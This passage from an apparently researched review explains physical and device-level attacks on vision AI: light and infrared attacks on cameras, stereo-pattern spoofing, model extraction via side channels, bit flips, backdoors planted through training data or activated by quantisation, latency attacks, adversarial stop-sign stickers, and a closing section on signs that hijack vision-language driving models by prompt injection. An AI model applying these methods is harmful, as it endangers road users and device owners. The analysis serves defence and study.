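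The cameras responded very differently. Two mainly became brighter, and an indoor security camera lost nearly half the contrast between a target and its background, although its full picture did not collapse. With a camera that did not merge exposures, 27% to 30% of frames also darkened by at least half, but few reached the 80% threshold. Some of the disturbance therefore comes from flashing light in general, not from merging exposures.

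The researchers also tested the comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs software called openpilot, in a stationary car outdoors with the lamp 3 metres directly ahead. The area around a traffic cone darkened by at least half in 23% of frames, and in the worst frame the cone's contrast with the background fell by 91%. A speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter instead, with glare around them. The display normally showed a green path on a clear road and a red one when something blocked the way, but under the pulses it showed neither. Domeke and colleagues did not examine the software's internal state, so the test doesn't show whether openpilot had failed to detect the cone. It also doesn't show how a moving car would behave.

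Distance, the lamp's angle and other light sharply limit the attack. On the iPhone, the median change in brightness fell from 61 units at 2 metres to 13 at 8 metres, and from 61 to 15 when the lamp pointed 30 degrees away from the camera. Dim room light (27 lux) reduced it from 60 units in darkness to 6. In simulations at night, the effect dropped steeply beyond about 10 metres, and in daylight it stayed below 8% even at the closest range. A fixed security camera at night is a much easier target than a car, which at 30 mph covers 10 metres in about three-quarters of a second and would give a roadside lamp very little time to work.

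One countermeasure checks each exposure before merging and discards any whose brightness doesn't fit. In 756 simulated night scenes, the check caught the corrupted exposure every time and reduced the median brightness error from 60% to 13%. The test was favourable because only the longest of three exposures was ever corrupted, and nobody designed the pulses to evade the check. The unoptimised program took 109 milliseconds per merged picture, more than twice the 50 milliseconds available at 20 frames a second. Some newer sensors avoid the problem by capturing bright and dark detail at the same moment, for example with two light-sensitive parts in each cell. Domeke and colleagues don't expect their attack to carry over directly to such sensors, but they did not test any.

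### Infrared light that only the camera records

Silicon sensors also respond to near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red that people can see. Depending on the sensor, it appears in the picture as red, purple or magenta. A filter over the sensor can block it, but Zimmer and colleagues report that car makers often leave this filter out because it costs money, reduces vision in low light and makes lane markings harder to detect. The researchers name systems by Mobileye and Mercedes as sensitive to near-infrared light.

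Their attack projects an infrared pattern onto a road sign from 2 metres away, using equipment that costs less than $50. They computed the patterns with expectation over transformation, the averaging method that Athalye and colleagues had used for the turtle. For each goal, they made ten patterns and tested them with a separate camera module without an infrared filter, about 4 metres from the sign. Light on the sign measured about 1,000 lux, roughly that of a dull overcast day. Every pattern worked indoors. Outdoors, nine of ten made a speed limit read as a chosen lower one, eight of ten made it read as a chosen higher one, and all ten made a stop sign read as a speed limit.

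In tests from a car passing the sign at 10 or 30 km/h, the patterns misled the network in 80% to 99% of frames. Movement matters less here than for a beam pointed at a lens, because the projector and the sign both stay still and the attacker has to align them only once. Sunlight is a bigger obstacle. In a simulated attack meant to make the network classify speed limits as the lowest one, the success rate fell from 92% at 2,000 lux to 41% at 4,000 lux, and direct sunlight reaches tens of thousands of lux.

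Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, put the light source on the sign itself. Their device has spinning arms with infrared lamps, which trace a glowing shape as a moving sparkler seems to draw a line. People see the sign through the nearly transparent blur of the arms. The camera records the whole shape only if its exposure lasts at least one full turn. Exposures in bright daylight are too short for that, so the attack suits dusk, night and indoor car parks.

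The researchers filmed signs from four distances and counted the share of video frames that each network misread. The table gives some of their results for a display 30 centimetres across showing the simpler of two shapes.

| Sign and network | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop, ConvNeXt small | 41% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop, YOLO11 | 0% | 44% | 100% | 100% |
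| Stop, Faster R-CNN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 km/h, ResNet-50 | 3% | 77% | 100% | 56% |
| 30 km/h, ConvNeXt small | 4% | 84% | 100% | 100% |

The networks read nearly all the signs correctly when the lamps were off and the arms kept spinning, so an attacker could leave the device in place and switch it on for one vehicle. The attack depended heavily on the display's position. When the researchers moved the display to a spot their simulation had not recommended, it misled the two networks they tried in at most 6% of frames at 5 and 10 metres.

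The low figures at 5 metres matter for cars with the spatial memorisation that Wang and colleagues found, because one correct detection, even a late one, may be enough for the car to register the sign. At 30 km/h, however, a car 5 metres away has only 0.6 seconds before it reaches the sign. Four other networks still misread the speed-limit sign in at least 98% of frames at that distance.

Kühr and colleagues also attached a smaller display to a speed-limit sign in an indoor car park and drove towards the sign at up to 10 km/h. Over five runs, seven networks misread between 23% and 98% of frames. Both infrared studies used real cameras but tested research models rather than a car's own recognition system. Zimmer and colleagues reported their findings to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla and two sensor makers.

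An infrared filter is the clearest hardware remedy in any of these studies. Kühr and colleagues filmed the same display with the same type of sensor, with and without a filter. Two networks misread every frame filmed without the filter and none filmed with it. However, the filter makes the camera see less well at night, when driver assistance may need the extra light most. Many security cameras use a movable filter that swings aside after dark, but that would remove the protection when this attack works best. A filter also doesn't block visible light, so a version of the spinning display with ordinary coloured lamps still caused misreadings, although people could see it.

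### Stabilisation, interference and a damaged lens

Drones, phones and some vehicle cameras correct for shaking. A motion sensor called a gyroscope measures how the camera turns, and the stabiliser moves the lens or shifts the picture in the opposite direction. The gyroscope contains a vibrating part, and sound near that part's natural frequency can disturb it. The stabiliser then corrects for movement that didn't happen, which blurs the picture. Electromagnetic interference affects the electronics instead, because wiring can pick up radio energy that adds false signals to the sensor's own.

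Zimmer and colleagues list ultrasonic signals and electromagnetic interference among known ways to disturb a camera, and *GhostImage* mentions interference that made light sensors report lighter or darker conditions. Both works cite these attacks in passing and give no ranges or success rates, so they are evidence that such attacks are possible but not a basis for estimating the risk. Makers should still be able to reduce that risk with ordinary engineering, by shielding the wiring, cushioning the gyroscope and comparing its readings with the movement visible in the picture.

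An attacker who can reach the camera can interfere with it without sending a signal. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small scratch on the front lens can change the distance that software estimates from the picture. The scratch scatters light to places where an intact lens would not send it. The attacker needs a short time at the vehicle and can then leave. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes a related attack by researchers in Munich, called a perspective-shift attack, in which someone puts tape over a camera or a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. This short notice gives no success rates or test conditions, so it shows little more than that both sensors can be reached from outside the car.

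Tampering avoids most of the limits on light attacks because a scratch or a piece of tape moves with the vehicle and never needs aiming. But the attacker has to visit every vehicle, whereas one altered sign affects all the traffic that passes it. An inspection could also catch a mark on the lens, and software could look for it because it stays in the same place in the picture while the scenery moves.

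### How stripes mislead a pair of cameras

Some cars, drones and robots judge distance with two cameras side by side, a method known as stereo vision. A nearby object appears at noticeably different horizontal positions in the two pictures, while a distant one barely shifts. The relation is simple:

distance = focal length × camera spacing / shift.

Here the focal length and the shift are both in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.2 metres apart, a shift of 20 pixels means a distance of 1,000 × 0.2 / 20 = 10 metres. If the software wrongly measures the shift as 10 pixels, the calculated distance doubles to 20 metres, and if it measures 40 pixels, the distance halves to 5 metres.

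Small pixel errors change the distance estimate more at long range. At 10 metres, an error of one pixel changes the estimate by about half a metre. At 50 metres, the true shift is only 4 pixels, so the same error gives an estimate of 40 or 67 metres. Placing the cameras further apart reduces this effect. With a spacing of 0.3 metres, which *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes as common in automated driving, the estimates at 50 metres would be 43 or 60 metres.

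To find the shift, the software has to recognise the same point in both pictures. For a point at position *x* in the left picture, it tries many shifts *d* and chooses the one with the lowest mismatch, *C*(*x*, *d*). Stripes cause trouble because each looks like its neighbours. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this for a pattern that repeats every *s* pixels:

*C*(*x*, *d*) ≈ *C*(*x*, *d* + *n* × *s*), for any whole number *n*.

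If the true shift is 20 pixels and the stripes repeat every 10, then shifts of 10, 20, 30 and 40 pixels fit about equally well, corresponding to distances of 20, 10, 6.7 and 5 metres. The ambiguity remains as the vehicle gets closer. At 5 metres the true shift has doubled to 40 pixels, but the stripes are now 20 pixels apart, so an error of one stripe can still double the estimated distance.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests in which several sensors, conventional matching programs and neural networks all showed this weakness. The tests included a real vehicle at a closed test site. In a driving scenario, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of another vehicle, which made part of it seem close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Fences and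 other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker, so makers have a reason to fix it even if they consider an attack unlikely. The university's account doesn't give the distance to the projected pattern, the size of the errors or how often they occurred, so it is hard to judge how well the attack would work in practice.

A repeated pattern alone is not always enough to distort the distance estimate. In an experiment in *DepthVanish*, a plain repeated pattern on a small patch produced an estimate that was only slightly wrong, at 7.1 metres instead of 7. The software can probably use the patch's edges and the surfaces around it to choose the right match. However, the Florida team found that a small pattern could influence the estimate if it was in the right place, so a pattern's structure and position seem to matter more than its size.

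The same researchers developed defences for the matching step. For conventional programs, they added a check that recognises repeated patterns and keeps the software from accepting a wrong match. For neural networks, they changed the models themselves instead of only training them on more striped pictures.

A third camera could also help, although it would not remove every false match. Suppose it forms a second pair with a spacing of 0.3 metres. In the striped example, the possible distances for this pair are 30, 15, 10, 7.5, 6 and 5 metres. This rules out the false reading of 20 metres, but the false reading of 5 metres fits both pairs, so the car might still brake for no reason.

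Attackers can also mislead lidar, although it does not depend on matching stripes. Duke University's *WARNING* (2022) reports an undetected attack that made nearby objects seem closer or further away to vehicle sensors, and its researchers suggested adding optical 3D vision as one possible protection. Stereo cameras could provide this, because false laser signals don't change an object's position in the two cameras' pictures. The protection is weaker if an attacker can mislead both sensors at once, which *SoK* (2026) explored in a simulation combining infrared light with false lidar signals.

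## Attacks on the model stored in the device

An attacker who has the device, or who breaks into it over its network connection, can attack the model directly rather than through the camera. Physical possession lets them open the case, read the storage, measure the electronics while they run and feed in as many images as they like. Network access lets them copy or replace files remotely, but gives them much less detailed information about the hardware.

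The risk also depends on whose device the attacker can access. A buyer who takes a unit apart learns something about every unit that runs the same model, but changing the model in that unit harms nobody else. To tamper with a victim's device, the attacker needs access to it or to the files its maker sends to it. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems*, make a similar distinction for phones. They consider it practical to study a model on the attacker's own phone, but much less practical to observe one running on somebody else's.

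### Copying the model file

Model extraction means copying a model's parameters or behaviour from a device or service. The easiest way is to copy the model file. Most of the evidence comes from phone apps, which researchers can download and unpack in large numbers. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) found most models in two standard folders, usually with file names that reveal their purpose. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites an earlier study in which 41% of apps with machine learning left their models unprotected, and researchers could still extract the models from 66% of the rest. If both figures refer to the same set of apps, models could be extracted from about 80% of the apps.

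Encryption often fails to protect a model stored on a phone, because the app has to decrypt the model before using it, and an attacker who controls the phone can then copy it from memory. A tool called DeMistify automates the extraction and also recovers the code that prepares the model's input. According to *NeuroDeX*, DeMistify got 83% of the models to run outside their apps.

Cars, drones and medical scanners usually keep the model in firmware, the software built into the device, so an attacker has to read a memory chip or obtain an update file. The phone figures don't show how hard that is. Unusual file formats and custom encryption also make extraction harder. Sometimes an attacker can instead tap a connection inside the machine. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) cites the Hermes attack, which extracted entire neural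 networks from unencrypted traffic between a computer and its graphics processor.

### Reading the model from power use and emissions

Even when the files and connections are well protected, the chip may leak information through side channels such as its power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions. A chip uses slightly more energy when more of its stored bits change, so its power use depends partly on the numbers it is processing.

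*TPUXtract* (2024) attacked Google's Edge TPU, a commercial chip that runs neural networks in small devices. The attack used the chip's electromagnetic emissions to recover the settings of each layer, such as its type and size, with 99.91% accuracy. The researchers tested it on networks in real use, including MobileNet V3 and ResNet-50. Their university, NC State, announced that they had recreated a stolen model with 99.91% accuracy. This appears to overstate the result, because the layer settings describe only the network's structure. A copy without the weights, the parameters that multiply each layer's inputs, cannot recognise anything until the attacker trains it.

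Recovering the weights is much harder. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, studied the problem for edge graphics processors such as NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which are common in robots and other embedded devices. They simulated the power measurements instead of taking them from a device, and assumed that the attacker already knew the layer settings. The attack relies on the sum that a chip builds up inside each layer:

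new total = old total + weight × input.

The attacker feeds in known pictures and records the device's power use for each one, called a trace. For the first weight, they try every 16-bit value between about −5 and 5. They calculate how many bits of the total would change for each picture with each candidate value, and keep the candidate whose results best match the traces. They then use that weight to calculate the total needed to test the next one, and continue this way through the whole network.

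The table shows how many noise-free traces the attacker needed to make a copy as accurate as the original. All three networks sorted small photographs into ten classes.

| Network | Layers | Weights | Accuracy of the original | Traces for an equally accurate copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 8 | 0.55 million | 84.5% | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 92.8% | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | 92.6% | Not achieved with 200,000 |

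A network's depth matters more than its size because the inputs to later layers vary less from picture to picture, so different candidates predict similar power use. Computing alone cost more than $5,000 in the failed attempt on ResNet-18.

A stolen copy can be as accurate as the original without matching it exactly. Even 150,000 traces did not recover every weight of the smallest network, because rounding hides small differences. For example, a 16-bit total between 8 and 16 can change only in steps of about 0.008, so adding either 0.0030 or 0.0031 to a total of 8 leaves it at 8, and the traces cannot distinguish the two weights. Differences lost in rounding also rarely affect the network's answer, so thieves can usually tolerate such errors.

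Real measurements contain noise, and the attack failed as noise increased. With a little added noise, attacking the smallest network took about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. Doubling the noise doubled that number, and at four times the noise even 800,000 traces were too few. Qaiss and colleagues then raised the noise by another factor of about 50 to match an earlier experiment on real hardware. At that level, 12.24 million traces recovered only 34% of the first-layer weights and under 2% of the second-layer weights of another trained network. A camera processing 20 pictures a second would take a week to produce that many traces.

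These results suggest that stealing a model by measuring a device's power use is unlikely for now, at least for networks that use 16-bit floating-point numbers. Many edge devices use 8-bit whole numbers instead, which avoid some of the rounding problems. The researchers say such models may be easier to extract, but they did not test any.

Other side-channel studies add to the range of possible targets but do not show full theft of a model. *Kraken* (2026) detected leakage at a distance, but from a desktop graphics card running a language model. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, used emissions from Google's Coral Edge TPU to recover the input instead of the model. This matters for privacy because the input might be a patient's scan or somebody's face.

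### From a black-box target to a white-box one

A stolen model file doesn't immediately allow a white-box attack. Models on phones can usually only produce answers, because developers leave out the functions that calculate gradients. REOM, a conversion tool, restores these functions by translating the model into a format that supports training. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that REOM converted 92.6% of 244 models.

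The attacker can then run PGD, or compute a printable patch, on their own computer. They need no queries to the target and can test thousands of versions before printing one. In tests by Mądry and colleagues, a direct attack reduced accuracy far more than one transferred from a poorly matched substitute model.

A partial copy can also help an attacker. Qaiss and colleagues kept the early layers they had recovered correctly and retrained the rest on ordinary labelled pictures. The more layers they had recovered, the less training data they needed and the more often adversarial examples made on the copy fooled the original. Attackers can sometimes start from a public model, because many developers adapt one instead of training their own. An attack by Huang and colleagues identified the public model behind an app and succeeded against 38 of 53 Android apps built this way.

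Access to a model doesn't guarantee a working attack, since a phone's owner normally decides what to photograph. Cars and drones are easier to target because they film whatever is in public view. An attacker who has copied a car's model still needs a pattern that fools it after being printed, seen from a distance and processed by the car's tracking software. If they have copied that software too, they can account for these conditions when calculating the pattern.

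### Changing the stored numbers

An attacker who can write to the device's memory can change the model itself. In the usual format for 8-bit weights, the top bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The weight 5 is stored as 00000101, or 4 + 1. Flipping its top bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 4 + 1 = −123. If the network multiplies the stored number by a step size of 0.008, the value it uses changes from 0.04 to about −0.98. Flipping the bottom bit would change 5 only to 4.

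Most random bit flips do little harm. A network with 25 million 8-bit weights has 200 million bits, and the attacker has to find the few that matter. A stolen copy of the model helps here too, because the attacker can use it to compute the gradients used in training, which show which weights affect the loss most.

Quantisation limits the damage from a single bit flip. One flip can change an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps, or about 1 in this example. A 32-bit floating-point number also stores an exponent, and flipping one bit there can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would swamp every other number in the layer. Quantisation's protection against single flips is real, unlike its apparent protection against adversarial examples, but an attacker may be able to flip several bits.

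The simplest way to change a model's weights is to edit the model file. Attackers without permission to edit it may be able to disturb the memory chip instead. On some chips, rapid repeated access to one row of cells flips bits in a neighbouring row, an effect known as Rowhammer. Checking the file at secure start-up would detect an edit, but not a bit that flips in memory later.

Huang and colleagues describe TYPHON as the first practical attack of this type on phone apps. Apps normally load their models as read-only files, so TYPHON builds a writable version and replaces its weights with new ones calculated without training. It can lower overall accuracy or add a hidden behaviour while ordinary inputs still give normal answers. The hardest part is finding the right weights, since most of them work together and a careless change spoils the whole model. Smith and Ingram cite a 2023 attack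 that made face recognition fail only for chosen people, which the usual accuracy tests would be unlikely to reveal.

### Backdoors from training data, downloads and updates

Attackers can also plant a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, in the model before it reaches the device. In 2017, Gu and colleagues added pictures with a small trigger and a false label to a network's training data. The trained network recognised ordinary stop signs but classified one with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. Testing the network on ordinary pictures doesn't expose the backdoor because none of them contains the trigger.

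Later work showed that an attacker can plant triggers by changing labels alone, without adding pictures. An outside labelling company or one dishonest employee could do this. Cherappa and colleagues warn that retraining on corrupted labels can strengthen the effect from one version of the model to the next. Devices that keep learning from their own sensors have a similar weakness, because a short period of false data may also affect the thresholds that engineers set from it.

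Makers who start from a downloaded model also inherit whatever its author put in it. An attacker can also add a backdoor to a finished model without training it. DeepPayload, one of the attacks Huang and colleagues review, extracts a model from an app and adds a branch that detects a trigger and changes the model's output. Anyone who inspects the model's structure can see the extra branch. A later method, BARWM, leaves the structure unchanged and hides a different, nearly invisible trigger in each image. Like other faint changes, these triggers work better in image files than in street scenes captured by a camera.

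Attackers can also alter the model through federated learning. Suppose a server averages the changes from 100 devices, and the legitimate ones barely change a certain parameter. An attacker who wants to raise it by 0.01 can send a change of 1.0 from a single device. If the server rejects such large changes, the attacker can register many fake devices. If 50 of the 100 devices are fake, each needs to send a change of only 0.02.

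An altered update can reach the whole fleet, but the maker can also use updates to remove a backdoor if someone notices it.

Some backdoors stay inactive until the model is quantised. In a simplified example, a trigger activates 400 inputs, each with a value of 1 and a weight of 0.006. A hidden unit changes the model's answer if the weighted sum of these inputs exceeds 3. At full precision the sum is 400 × 0.006 = 2.4, so the backdoor stays inactive. Quantisation with a step size of 0.01 rounds each weight up to 0.01, which raises the sum to 4 and activates the backdoor. An ordinary picture that activates 100 of the inputs gives a sum of 0.6 before rounding and 1 afterwards, both below the threshold.

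Huang and colleagues describe a test in which Ma and colleagues planted a dormant backdoor in a full-precision model, then applied the standard conversion to 8-bit weights used for phones. The backdoor was undetectable until the conversion activated it. The attacker therefore needs no access to the conversion software. Smith and Ingram cite similar attacks on object detectors. A device maker could carefully inspect a downloaded model, convert it and unknowingly ship an active backdoor, so the converted version needs its own tests.

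### Overloading the detector with false objects

A device can also fail by giving its result too late. An object detector normally produces several overlapping boxes for each object, and a step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the rest.

A latency attack alters the picture so that the detector proposes a huge number of phantom objects. If these boxes hardly overlap, the step deletes almost none of them and has to compare nearly every pair. For *n* boxes, that takes:

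*n* × (*n* − 1) / 2 comparisons.

With 100 boxes this takes 4,950 comparisons, and with 10,000 it takes about 50 million, roughly ten thousand times as many.

Chen (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Resilience and Efficiency in Computer Vision Models*, studied these attacks on edge devices. He identified removing duplicate boxes as the main weakness, but found that most of the extra time came from minor page faults. These occur when a program first uses a section of memory and the operating system has to interrupt it to assign that memory. A longer list of boxes needs more memory and so causes more page faults. Counting only the comparisons would therefore underestimate the delay, which depends on how the software manages memory as well as on the chip's speed.

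The delay matters most where the device has little time to spare. At 20 frames a second, it has 50 milliseconds for each frame. If removing duplicate boxes normally takes 2 milliseconds, a tenfold increase may still fit, but a hundredfold increase takes 200 milliseconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels 2.7 metres. Developers can reserve memory in advance or limit the number of boxes, though with a limit, phantom objects with high scores could push real ones off the list.

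Attackers can also slow a model through its training data. Some chips save time and energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and an attack called sponge poisoning trains the model to produce fewer zeros. Huang and colleagues cite a test on phone processors in which sponge poisoning raised energy use and delay without lowering accuracy. The attack has little effect on chips that don't skip zeros, so an attacker has to know which chip the target uses.

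### Whether ordinary intrusion is easier

Many of these attacks begin with ordinary hacking, so an intruder may not need adversarial examples at all. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, argue that cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks. They cite "Real attackers don't compute gradients", a 2023 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues.

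An attacker who can edit the device's software could delete the label "person" from the output. This would work every time, whereas a printed patch may fail against the finished product. The attacker doesn't have to change the model. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that made the original model perform worse by repackaging Android apps with code that altered how they resized, rotated or coloured pictures before recognition.

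There is also evidence that real attackers use the software supply chain. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 investigators found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The files used a format that can run hidden code when opened, and similar files were still turning up a year later. In late 2022, an attacker published a harmful package under the name of a component of PyTorch, a popular tool for building neural networks. Some developers' computers installed it instead of the real component, and it collected user names and private files.

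Ordinary software flaws are also common in these tools. *Edge Learning for 6G-enabled Internet of Things* (Ferrag, Friha and colleagues) reports more than 300 conventional vulnerabilities in a widely used neural-network framework in 2021. It also describes a test on a commercial antivirus product that used machine learning. Researchers added selected text strings to malicious files, which then escaped detection in all ten of the leading cases and nearly 90% of a larger sample. The test used files instead of images, but it shows that simple changes can fool a commercial recognition product.

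These cases support a narrower claim than the one Smith and Ingram make. The malicious models and the false package attacked developers' computers, and neither is known to have changed what a camera recognised. The number of flaws in a framework doesn't show how many an attacker could reach on a locked-down device. Smith and Ingram also limit their claim to attackers who already have "cyber access", which leaves out how hard it is to get in. Getting in may be easy for a home camera with a weak password and hard for a car that accepts only signed updates.

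Someone with a printed sign needs no access at all, and better protection against intrusion doesn't make the sign any less effective.

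## From a misread road scene to a wrong driving decision

Much of the public worry about printed signs goes back to an experiment in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). A few black and white stickers on a stop sign made a neural network read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The experiment did not test any car's own recognition system, although news reports said such stickers could confuse self-driving cars. Later tests on real cars gave more mixed results.

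### The stickers on the stop sign

The researchers tested a white-box attack on two classifiers they had built. One learned 17 common American signs and labelled 91% of its test pictures correctly. The other learned German signs, with American stop signs swapped in because the team had no German ones to photograph, and scored 95.7%. Both received pictures already cropped to the sign, so neither had to find it in a street scene.

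Their method, RP2, resembles the averaging technique that produced the 3D-printed turtle. It looks for the pattern with the smallest value of:

size of the change + penalty for unprintable colours + average loss for the label "speed limit 45".

The average covers real photographs of the sign from different distances and angles as well as simulated views, since a simulation can miss physical effects. The researchers first calculated a change to the whole sign to find where the network was most sensitive. They then confined the change to sticker-shaped areas in those places, and the result looked like ordinary graffiti.

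They photographed the altered signs from 15 fixed combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. They also filmed some of the signs with a phone from a car approaching from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, and gave the classifier every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen.

| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier | Fixed positions | Frames from the moving car |
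|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American signs | 67% | Not tested |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of these successes were narrow. From 5 feet away at a 45-degree angle, the first classifier gave the sign with abstract stickers a 37% probability of being a speed limit sign and a 31% probability of being a stop sign. The hand-cropping also helped the attack. With random crops that still contained most of the sign, the chosen label came up 70% of the time on the first classifier and 60% on the second. The two classifiers were wrong more often than that, 90% and 100% of the time, and missing a stop sign can be dangerous whatever label it gets instead.

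A car has to detect a sign in the camera image before it can classify it. Another group replied to the RP2 attack with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues answered that their attack had targeted classifiers, and they later extended it to the detector YOLO. Wang and colleagues tested that 2018 version on cars.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, overstates the original result when it claims that the altered sign can "confuse an autonomous vehicle from any distance and viewpoint". The original drive-by test used only one straight road and a phone.

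Newer work often has the same limits. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, designed patches that follow the edge of a sign, where drivers are less likely to notice them than on the number or arrow. They report success rates of up to 90% and say printed versions kept working from different distances and angles. However, they treat sign recognition as labelling a picture of a sign, so their figures leave out how a car finds the sign and combines dozens of frames into one reading.

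### What happened with four cars on sale

Wang and colleagues tested attacks on four recent car models, which they borrowed or rented, and found that 28 of their 30 set-ups had no effect. To protect the makers, they do not say which four they chose from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both, which gave five functions to attack. The 30 set-ups came from attacking each function with three methods and two stand-in models. All the cars read the unaltered signs correctly in every run.

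On the car that recognised both stop and speed-limit signs, two of the six set-ups against the stop-sign function worked, and each hid the sign in all three runs. One used RP2 with Faster R-CNN as the stand-in model, and the other used SIB with YOLOv5. All 24 set-ups against the other four functions failed, including the six against the same car's speed-limit function.

The overall success rate of 6.7% is therefore a poor guide to the risk for any particular car, because two patterns worked every time on the vulnerable model and none worked on the others. An attacker could also rent the model they want to target, try several patterns in an empty car park, and use only the one that works.

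The 51.6% average in the original papers should also be compared cautiously with the car results, because those papers tested research models and usually measured success as a share of frames, whereas the car tests counted whole approaches to a sign. Wang and colleagues also ran the three attacks on six research models and scored them both ways. Their adjusted figures account for spatial memorisation, in which the car stores a detected sign until it has passed it.

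| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Sign hidden from research models, share of frames | Sign hidden from research models, adjusted for memory | Set-ups that worked on cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 42.6% | 14.5% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 0 of 10 |
| Average | 51.6% | 39.1% | 12.6% | 2 of 30 |

Most of the drop appears when the researchers change the measure, before they test any commercial car. Two successes in 30 are also too few to distinguish a true rate of 6.7% from one of 12.6%. So the results don't show that commercial systems resist these patterns better than research models do, but they do show that the published percentages are a poor guide to what happens in a car.

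Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason for the low success rate, but their results fit this only partly. All six attacks failed on the car that did not store stop signs, while both successes came on a car that did. The comparison is imperfect because one brief display of the sign counted as a failed attack on either car. Still, the simplest explanation for most of the failures is that the patterns didn't transfer to the makers' networks.

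The researchers also estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. To get this figure, they added up all the sales of the five candidate brands. The estimate is probably too high, because they tested one model each from only four of those brands, and a maker may use different cameras or software in its other models.

### How sign memory changes the odds

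On a car that stores detections, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment of the approach, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once. If each attack has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of five independent moments, the hiding attack works 3.1% of the time and the appearing attack works 96.9% of the time.

The number of moments depends on the car's speed:

number of moments = detection distance / (speed × time needed to store a sign).

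The cars stored a sign that was visible for one second, and may need less time. If a car detects signs from 30 metres away and needs a full second to do so, it has about 2.2 chances to detect a sign when approaching at 30 mph. An attack with an independent 50% chance of blocking each detection then hides the sign for the whole approach 21% of the time. At 5 mph, the speed of the tests, the car has about 13 chances, and the probability of hiding the sign falls below one in ten thousand. On this model, slow tests make hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on an ordinary road.

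The two successful attacks hid the stop sign in every run even at 5 mph, which would be extremely unlikely if each moment succeeded or failed independently. This is further evidence that neighbouring moments tend to succeed or fail together. If an attack had a 50% chance of success at each of five independent moments, it would have a 3.1% chance of hiding a sign and a 96.9% chance of making one appear. If the moments were completely linked, both chances would be 50%. The true chances probably lie between these extremes, so appearing attacks keep their advantage, but it may be much smaller than it would be if the moments were independent.

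SIB has both a hiding and an appearing version, so the two can be compared directly on research models. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the hiding version succeeded in about three times as many frames as the appearing version. After the adjustment for memory, the order reversed, with 87.6% for appearing and 45.1% for hiding. When the attack had to transfer to other models, the adjusted figures were 64.2% for appearing and 12.4% for hiding.

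An appearing attack may also work nearly as well in a crude form as in a refined one. Wang and colleagues tested an improvement to RP2 that nests one pattern inside another, for near and far views. Nesting raised the success rate by 22 percentage points when they counted frames. After the adjustment, it added only one or two points because the simpler version already scored 98.2%.

False signs look like the bigger threat in these figures, but Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on their four cars. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers tried an appearing attack on one Tesla model and ran each test once. The adjusted figures for appearing attacks will remain estimates from research models until somebody tests these attacks on several cars.

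Memory has a less predictable effect on attacks that swap one sign for another, such as the original stickers. If a car keeps its first reading, the attacker has to fool it from far away, where the pattern covers few pixels. If each new reading replaces the last, the result depends on what the car reads just before it reaches the sign. Wang and colleagues did not test which rule their cars follow. With a stop sign, a driver might see the right and wrong signs alternate on the display.

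### Signs that a model reads as orders

The attacks described so far all exploit networks that identify objects. Some experimental vehicles instead use a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images in words. A developer can prompt it for the car's next action and pass the answer to the controls. The model can reason about unusual scenes, but it also reads any text in view and may treat that text as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection.

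Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether a sign could take over such a vehicle's decisions. The name stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI". Their attacker cannot see the model's parameters, but can send it pictures in advance and knows the standing instructions its developer gave it. The aim is to find one sign that works in many views of a scene:

maximise the number of pictures in which the model, shown the sign, gives the attacker's chosen answer.

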